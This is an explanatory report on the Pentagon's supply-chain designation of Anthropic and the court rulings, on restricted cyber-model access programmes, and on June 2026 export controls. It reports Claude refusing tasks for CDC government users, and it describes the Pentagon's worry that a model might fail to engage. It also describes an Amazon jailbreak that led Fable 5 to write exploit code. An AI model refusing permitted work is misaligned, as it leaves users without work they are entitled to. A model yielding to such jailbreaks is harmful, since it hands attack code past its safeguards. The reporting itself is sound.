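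The government had weakened this reply by saying in another filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly train its moral and policy views into a model, whatever the contract allowed. By that reasoning, Lin noted, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company.

The due process ground was that Anthropic had not been given a hearing. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice, and a chance to object, before it takes away a protected interest. Damage to reputation is not enough by itself, but it can be when combined with the loss of a legal right, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for government work. Lin thought a hearing would have made a difference, because Michael's memorandum rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach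 a deployed model, that such a model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and by the summer it had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere. If the government had shown Anthropic the memorandum in March, the company's engineers could probably have cleared up the mistake quickly.

The remaining ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to impose a boycott on contractors and that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk. The department conceded procedural errors, and she found that they were not harmless. She also struck down decisions to stop using Claude by eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland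 Security, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on this point because the record did not show that they had taken final action. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order had breached the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington saw the dispute differently from the start. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, they refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their order, as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*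 (2026), described the impetus for the designation as a refusal by Anthropic, which left little room for the idea that the company's public statements had caused it.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of the statute, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. They accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive on Anthropic's part under section 3252, but said that FASCSA does not require one.

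Katsas wrote that Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contractual limits through training, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. It ruled that a chance for Anthropic to respond after the exclusion was enough because the matter was urgent. It found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, since the company had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without reprisal and the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it.

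Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something hostile or deceptive because it ends a list that begins with sabotage. On the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must either give way to the secretary or count as a national security threat.

### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. They disagree directly about speech, and Lin's account fits the documents better. Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had increased, which is hard to reconcile with a finding of no causal connection. Still, the majority had a point that Amodei's earlier advocacy had not harmed the company. Anger at the refusal and at the publicity probably both played a part, and it is harder to say whether the refusal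 alone would have been enough.

The judges also differ over what Anthropic can do to a model. Lin described the Pentagon's usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. The D.C. majority pointed to cases in which Claude had refused tasks for government users. The government had raised one such incident before Lin. It occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must instead train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests.

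The government's best technical argument is that testing may miss something. Its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a physical device (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, Associated Press). At the argument in Washington, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (*Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Bloomberg Government). But this is true of every provider's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the rest, which left only its argument that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

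A ruling based on what a supplier can do will apply to many suppliers. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks about a logistics contractor that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection.

### The position in late November 2026

The FASCSA designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges (*en banc*). The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, and ignored evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, is among those who support a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security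 Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Such petitions usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's decision should help Anthropic.

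Lin's permanent injunction in California stands. News outlets expected the government to appeal, but there had been no further action when National Law Review published *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* soon after the September ruling.

Since Lin's judgment, Trump's order is no longer a reason for civilian agencies to avoid Claude, though no agency has to use it. But defence contractors whose contracts contain the clause FAR 52.204-30 may not use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some firms may give up Anthropic's products altogether. The Pentagon was already leaving Anthropic, and Michael said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other providers, including OpenAI and Google.

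Meanwhile, other parts of the government were moving towards working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy Mythos. White House officials also discussed collaborating with the company on it. (The government's June export controls on Anthropic's models were a separate matter.) Lin took these dealings as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur, but the dealings may simply show that different officials wanted different things.

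### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, according to Urwin. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI also announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. The terms, as OpenAI publicly described them, look close to what Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI says the Pentagon may not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, in autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

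OpenAI said that, besides the contract, it would protect these limits by running the models in its own cloud deployment, keeping control of its safety systems, and involving staff with security clearance. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". She said a model that customers can reach only through a cloud API cannot be put directly into a weapon or a sensor.

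OpenAI's limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memorandum, which required "any lawful use" in every AI contract. They may only restate what the law and the Pentagon's own rules already forbid, in which case the department gave up nothing. Or they may restrict it further, in which case it gave OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic. Which is true depends on the exact wording, particularly on whether a later change in law or policy would loosen the limits. Amodei took the harsher view in an internal memorandum that leaked in March, calling the safety arrangements "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

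The Pentagon's main fear about Anthropic was that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation. Yet a company that hosts the model in its own cloud, with its own safety systems and staff, would seem to have more opportunity to do that than one that delivers a fixed model and cannot access it afterwards. The Pentagon may have negotiated safeguards against this, or it may have trusted OpenAI more.

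### Who should decide what the military may do

The argument for the Pentagon is that voters elect the Congress that passes laws on war and surveillance and the president who commands the armed forces within those laws, and courts can hear complaints. Amodei is unelected, and if each supplier adds its own rules, the limits on national defence depend on which company won the contract. A future supplier's rules may be much less attractive than Anthropic's. Thayer (2026) makes the operational version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of something critical to a mission creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

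The Pentagon also had a practical problem that its critics tend to overlook. It had received Claude largely through other contractors' products, and letting its agreement with Anthropic lapse would not have removed those copies. It therefore needed some measure that applied to its subcontractors.

Anthropic can best reply by accepting most of this. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed a supplier's ordinary freedom not to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and he offered to leave. The maker of a model also knows things about its failures that a general or a legislator may not. And "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the law predates the technology. The department's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court or Congress may not look at the question for years.

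Lin, Thayer and Anthropic all accept that the Pentagon may choose a supplier that imposes no limits. The dispute in court was about whether it may also label a supplier it rejects a security risk and keep its contractors from dealing with that supplier. The elected government has the stronger claim to decide how the military uses AI when Congress has considered a use and permitted it. If the law doesn't address a use only because nobody foresaw it, a supplier's refusal at least makes someone ask whether it should be allowed. But a company cannot settle that question, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

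### What Congress and the public could see

Pentagon officials could read the usage terms from the day the department accepted them. Members of Congress could have asked for the terms at any time, but they would first have needed to know there was an issue to ask about. The terms had been in use for months by January, when Amodei published an essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Press reports of the disagreement, based on unnamed sources, appeared in January and February.

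Section 3252 requires the secretary to notify congressional committees when he excludes a supplier, and to give his reasons. Hegseth wrote to them when he made the designation. The statute also requires him to find that no less drastic measure was reasonably available, but his letters did not describe the ones he had considered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The duty to notify applies only when the government excludes a supplier, so it does not require him to tell Congress what a supplier has agreed to while the relationship is going well.

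Most of what the public knows came out through the lawsuit. The record includes about three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, with their drafts, and the memorandum behind the designation, which Anthropic first saw in the litigation. The public can therefore see Anthropic's negotiations in far more detail than those of the companies that accepted the Pentagon terms Anthropic refused. Comparing the deals means comparing a court record with OpenAI's description of its own contract.

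Hegseth's January memorandum makes terms somewhat more uniform by prescribing the same permission for every AI contract the Pentagon signs. The instruction that Lin quoted concerns what a contract must allow, not who may read it. It also lets providers differ in how they host and supervise their models, which is where OpenAI says its real protections lie. The FASCSA clauses do create a duty to report, but it covers a contractor's use of Anthropic's products, and the reports go to the government. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. Those reports might show that something had gone wrong without showing what the contract permitted.

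A duty to disclose usage terms could be narrow, requiring the Pentagon to publish the clause on permitted and prohibited uses but letting it keep the price, the systems and the operations secret. Officials might object that an enemy would learn what American models will not do. That concern is fair for detailed technical limits, which a committee could read in confidence, but weaker for a general clause such as Anthropic's two limits, which have been public since early 2026. Michael's recorded complaint about the publicity was that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations.

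## Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber: providers choose who gets restricted models

The Pentagon already had access to Claude when it quarrelled with Anthropic over how it could use the model, but in April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that most of their customers could not get. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that Anthropic had picked. A week later OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives computer security workers who verify their identity access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. The most permissive of these was a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

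Anthropic chose its users, while OpenAI let users apply for access. The difference was smaller than it looked, and by the end of the year each company had adopted much of the other's approach.

### Two different kinds of model

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that proved exceptionally good at breaking software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance.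 This is the company's own account, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg did patch the two flaws.

GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Ordinary customers still had GPT-5.4 with its usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the company did not intend the preview of the next model in the series, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive.

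A security team that OpenAI turned down therefore still had much the same model, but with more refusals. A company outside Glasswing had to use Claude Opus 4.6, which was substantially weaker at this work in Anthropic's own tests. I expect any company would restrict the stronger model more tightly, whatever its views on open access, so the two policies don't clearly show a difference in those views.

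### How many had access

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners for Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations. Press reports of the launch give totals from 40 to 50, mainly because journalists counted differently. Fortune (2026) reported "roughly 40 more", which is easy to mistake for the total. On 2 June, Anthropic put the number of initial partners at roughly 50. It added about 150 more that day, which would bring the programme to about 200 members once the newcomers had met the security requirements.

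OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but most members got existing models with fewer refusals. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers and began with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, whose number it did not give. The programme's totals are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 50, which covers access to one model.

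### Eligibility and the published criteria

Most organisations could not apply for Glasswing, though people who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme called Claude for Open Source. Many of the partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme, so the company had chosen them in private.

Anthropic said it wanted organisations that built or maintained critical software infrastructure. For future rounds, it promised priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. A firm that writes hospital software could conclude from this that it resembled the partners, but not whether it qualified or, if it did not, what it lacked.

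OpenAI presented its programme as an answer to this problem. It wanted "clear, objective criteria" and identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and it hoped to automate more of the process over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". CyberScoop repeated that statement in May, when OpenAI put its security products under the new name Daybreak.

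An identity check can be objective because it tests whether a document such as a passport is genuine. But it establishes only who someone is, and a criminal can hold a genuine passport, so OpenAI also has to judge whether the applicant is a legitimate defender and how much trust the work deserves. By late November 2026, OpenAI listed the factors in its review as identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An applicant cannot tell whether it meets the last factor, just as the hospital supplier could not tell whether it met Anthropic's description. That factor also favours large organisations over small ones, as does Anthropic's concern for widely used code.

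### What users could do, and what the companies recorded

Anthropic expected its partners to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks that test a system's defences). It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was not much of an obstacle at first. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

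In May, OpenAI published examples of how its access levels differed. It asked the models to write a working exploit, or attack code, for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner to find vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote and documented the exploit but refused to run it against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it, and it did so against a test service. Because OpenAI published these examples, they show the boundaries it intended, not how reliably the models keep to them.

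Companies in the OpenAI programme also sign a contract, which OpenAI's Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, sets out in full. They may use the models only for defensive work that OpenAI has approved. They may not share or resell access, and they must report any suspected misuse of their login credentials at once. A false statement in the application is a serious breach. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Companies must also cover third-party claims arising from misuse of their credentials, and OpenAI lifts the usual limits on their liability. A small security firm might reasonably hesitate over that clause, since claims arising from one stolen password could exceed the value of the business.

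Both companies want to see what permitted users do. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI warned in April that users of its more permissive models might not get zero data retention, particularly if they came through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose. Anthropic's launch announcement did not describe any monitoring of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's later *Cyber Verification Program* requires data retention unless a customer has an exemption. It also excludes most customers of Amazon's Bedrock platform, because Bedrock does not yet let people review the automated safety warnings.

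Monitoring matters because providers approve accounts, and other people may get hold of them. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos, so a list of permitted users does not show who is using the model. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its own checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on them only in combination with its other safeguards.

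### What happens after a refusal

In April, a company that Anthropic did not invite had no decision to appeal. OpenAI's applicants can receive a refusal, but they can do little about it. Some can try verification again. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or explain the checks behind the result. People in some regions cannot get approval at all.

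In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that the identity check succeeded but OpenAI's site kept displaying messages that it could not verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. According to the user, support staff said they could not escalate the case or find out what was wrong. One unconfirmed complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it fits OpenAI's own description of what its support staff can do.

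By mid-November, OpenAI had found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told these users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Anthropic now lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days and suggests sending stronger evidence. Applicants who qualify for a lower level of access get it while Anthropic considers the rest of their request. The company does not describe an appeal to anyone uninvolved in the original decision. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate more than one that Anthropic has misjudged, because the misjudged firm may send the same papers to the same reviewers without learning what they objected to.

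The fear of helping impostors may justify keeping the reasons from an applicant, but not from an independent reviewer.

### How the designs came together

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed on 9 June that the leading laboratories were converging on "selective access". They converged further over the following months. In August OpenAI replaced its earlier levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and added Mythos 5.1 to it. The programme had previously relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In early December the tiers were as follows.

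| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Decision normally due in two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; US government takes part in the review |
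| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Newest models keep their standard safeguards in most cases |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval |

A hospital that wasn't invited in April could now apply for Mythos itself. To get Defense Access, it would have to verify its business, describe its security work and confirm basic protections such as two-step login. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for specific evidence. An established testing firm can show, for example, that it belongs to a recognised association of incident-response teams or that it was recently credited with finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a year of business registration, two testers with recognised qualifications and a redacted report or client reference.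 Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee approval, but applicants can judge roughly whether they qualify. Anthropic had published nothing this specific when it selected the first Glasswing partners.

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened access at the top of its range. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both new tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, according to OpenAI, individuals could not apply for Red, though a few might have access as an exception. Organisations already in Red needed another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model.

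OpenAI has widened access to its middle tier but still limits the top tier to a selected group, and the difference between them is large. OpenAI tested its August models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as linking several flaws together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test to measure permissiveness toward such requests, so it exaggerates the difference for everyday defensive work, where Blue removes many of the obstacles. But an independent researcher who studies advanced exploits gets very little from the tier open to individuals.

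### What governments knew

Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with US officials when it announced the model. It said the talks covered the model's abilities in attack and defence, but did not name the agencies or say when the talks had begun. The Pentagon was shutting the company out as a supply-chain risk even as its own National Security Agency was reportedly starting to deploy Mythos. No US agency was among the named launch partners.

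Governments abroad had uneven access too. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model, while the Bank of England could not find out why British banks were waiting for it. The June expansion brought in NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays. That was eight weeks after the first American companies had publicly received the model. (The EU's own request for Mythos is a separate matter.)

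In spring 2026 the White House reportedly objected to a wider release of Mythos. Anthropic then announced the June expansion after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The objection may have delayed the expansion or changed the list of new members, or officials may have dropped it once they had seen Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's announcement does not mention an objection, so it does not show which of these happened. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company or the White House was responsible for a particular organisation having to wait until June.

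Such an objection can influence a company even if it isn't an order. Anthropic was suing the administration at the time and still hoped to work with it, so it had good reason to take an official's displeasure seriously. Congress or a court would find this influence hard to examine, because there may be no decision to review.

By October, Anthropic had acknowledged that it reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". Officials who take part in the reviews will know a good deal about who wants these capabilities. Anthropic does not say which agency takes part, what the agency looks for or whether it can block an applicant, so a refused applicant will not know whose decision it was. In addition to this arrangement, the government selected partners under Executive Order 14409.

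OpenAI's published rules do not give the government a comparable role. The company said in May that conversations with federal and state government security leaders had informed its approach. It also offers Government Trusted Access for Cyber, a version of the programme for government work. Contractors may use that version only to support an approved government task, and OpenAI bars everyone in it from offensive operations. Government customers can see the terms of their own contracts, but not which other applicants OpenAI has turned away.

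### The terms offered to academic researchers

Programmes that give researchers ordinary frontier models are a useful comparison, because less is at stake and the terms are easier to find. *After the Award* examines how completely they describe what they offer. Its author, Olga Lavinda, is a chemist at Yeshiva University. She identified 15 candidate programmes on 19 September 2026 and included those that met four conditions. A programme had to:

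1. provide frontier models, access to them through an API, or computing suitable for AI;
2. name academic or nonprofit researchers as eligible or as its intended users;
3. publish its terms without requiring a login, a confidentiality agreement or a sales call;
4. be open to applications, or have announced a future round.

Ten programmes qualified, six of them run by frontier laboratories. Another five did not qualify, two because they offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI and three because their deadlines had passed.

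Nine of the ten programmes stated at least one eligibility condition. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that a researcher's university would have to meet, but found only three. The gaps were in what happens after the award. Six programmes did not say how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven did not say who was responsible for how the access was used or for the people a researcher added. In eight or nine, the terms did not make clear that a researcher could go from the award to the intended work without a further step by the institution. That count includes unclear cases, so it does not mean that eight or nine programmes obstruct researchers.

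The results are ranges because Lavinda used an AI model to help code the documents in two separate passes, and the passes sometimes disagreed. They agreed completely on duration, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.275 for the route from award to use and 0.355 for responsibility. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Even complete agreement does not show that the coding was accurate, since both passes may misread a page in the same way.

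The study also follows one award at a US university. Lavinda, who ran the research team herself, asked the university whether her students could use the team's 25 accounts. After 18 days she had received only an automatic ticket. The case shows that an award can get stuck between the provider and the institution, but not how often this happens.

The study does not cover Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber. Its third condition would exclude any programme whose terms are confidential, so it describes the more open programmes. The restricted programmes are more specific in two respects. OpenAI's contract clearly specifies who pays if an account is misused. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing, and it has published the number of flaws its partners found, whereas most of the academic programmes reported no results. The companies seem to be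 precise when they face a risk themselves or have a success to report, and less precise about how they choose who gets access.

### Whether a company should choose

The objection to Glasswing is that a private company decided which organisations would be safer than others. Axios called the two providers a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against attacks, were both launch partners, and a rival without Mythos Preview had to explain to customers why it was using a weaker tool.

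At least four of the 11 outside launch partners had a financial tie to Anthropic, which chose them. Amazon and Google had invested in the company, and Microsoft and Nvidia had said they would. I doubt that these ties explain the choice, because the four firms supply operating systems, browsers, cloud services and chips that much of the world depends on, and disinterested experts would probably have picked them all. Outsiders cannot make the same check on the 40 or so other organisations, because Anthropic did not name them.

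Anthropic's best defence is that waiting would have done more damage. The model could find serious flaws faster than people could repair them. Releasing it to everyone on 7 April would have given it to attackers too, while withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place until another laboratory built something similar, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. A small group of companies with widely used software could use that time to protect many people outside the group. Where a fix was not ready, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a digital fingerprint that could later prove what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

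This defence depends partly on what delays software repairs. By June, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. If so, giving the model to many more people who hunt for flaws in the same open-source programs would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue, which is a strong reason to keep the programme small. The case is much weaker for private systems. A bank or hospital with its own code has no such queue, and its flaws go unfound for as long as it is outside the programme.

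Anthropic can also argue that no public body was ready to choose who got access, which seems right for April. Government institutes knew how to test models, but testing a model doesn't involve ranking the organisations that want it, and setting up a body to do so could easily have used up much of the 6 to 12 months. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. The government might not have been more open than Anthropic, since the White House had a view on who should get Mythos and also acted without a published rule.

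Anthropic had to choose who got access because there was no public body to do it. But it could have accepted applications from outsiders and published what it would count as evidence without anyone's permission, and it did neither. OpenAI accepted applications the same month, though for a less dangerous model. A company should be allowed some weeks to improvise when it discovers that its new model can break into almost everything. But Anthropic had had two months by the June expansion, and it did not publish detailed requirements for Mythos until October.

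OpenAI keeps much of the control over who gets access, despite its refusal to decide centrally who may defend themselves. It writes the criteria, runs the checks, sets the tiers and can end access when it likes. Its approach is still valuable because organisations can apply at any time, including those the company has never heard of. Automation may also make the decisions more consistent. But if the automated check is wrong, the applicant may find that nobody has the authority to correct it, whereas an executive who left a hospital off a list can reverse that decision.

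The April selection also has lasting effects. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, its highest tier. A newcomer to that tier must show that it has permission to test critical systems, explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and then go through a review that involves the US government. Anthropic's announcement does not say that existing members have to do the same.

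## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In spring 2026 the White House reportedly objected to a wider release of Mythos, but Anthropic still decided who got access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the restriction was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

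### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Before the release, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were to be expected.

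Researchers at Amazon found one within days. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later disclosed. Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large US banks planned to use it (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*). Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly made the call himself. ChinaTalk dates the call to Thursday 11 June, but Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) dates Amazon's warning to 12 June. If the later date is right, officials had only hours to check the claim before they acted.

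The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentions no such request and says that officials had provided only verbal evidence and that their letter did not explain the concern in any detail. Both accounts could be true. If officials asked by telephone for the withdrawal of a model with hundreds of millions of users, over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, the company may well have refused.

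The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Axios' unnamed sources said Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, so the 90 minutes were probably meant for carrying out the order rather than contesting it.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations.

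The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, because the person can take the knowledge home. This is called a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting colleague from India, the explanation counts as an export to India. For this purpose, a foreign person is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order applied the same idea to the two models, so it covered a researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices as well as a user in Paris.

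Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and a payment card or internet address reveals little about citizenship. Checking was even harder for people who used the models through business customers. Many of these customers build Claude into coding tools, sales software and automated agents, so one company's account may pass on requests from thousands of people whom Anthropic never deals with. Greenberg Traurig warned that the rule could extend to foreign employees and contractors who used the models only indirectly. A violation could bring criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from all users and kept its other models, including Opus 4.8, available.

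Few organisations had Mythos 5, so Anthropic might eventually have been able to separate permitted users from the rest, though hardly in one evening. The shutdown also gave American customers a reason to complain to their own government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

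### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. This lets BIS act at once, without publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that the government does not make them public. The Anthropic letter was broader than earlier ones.

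Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
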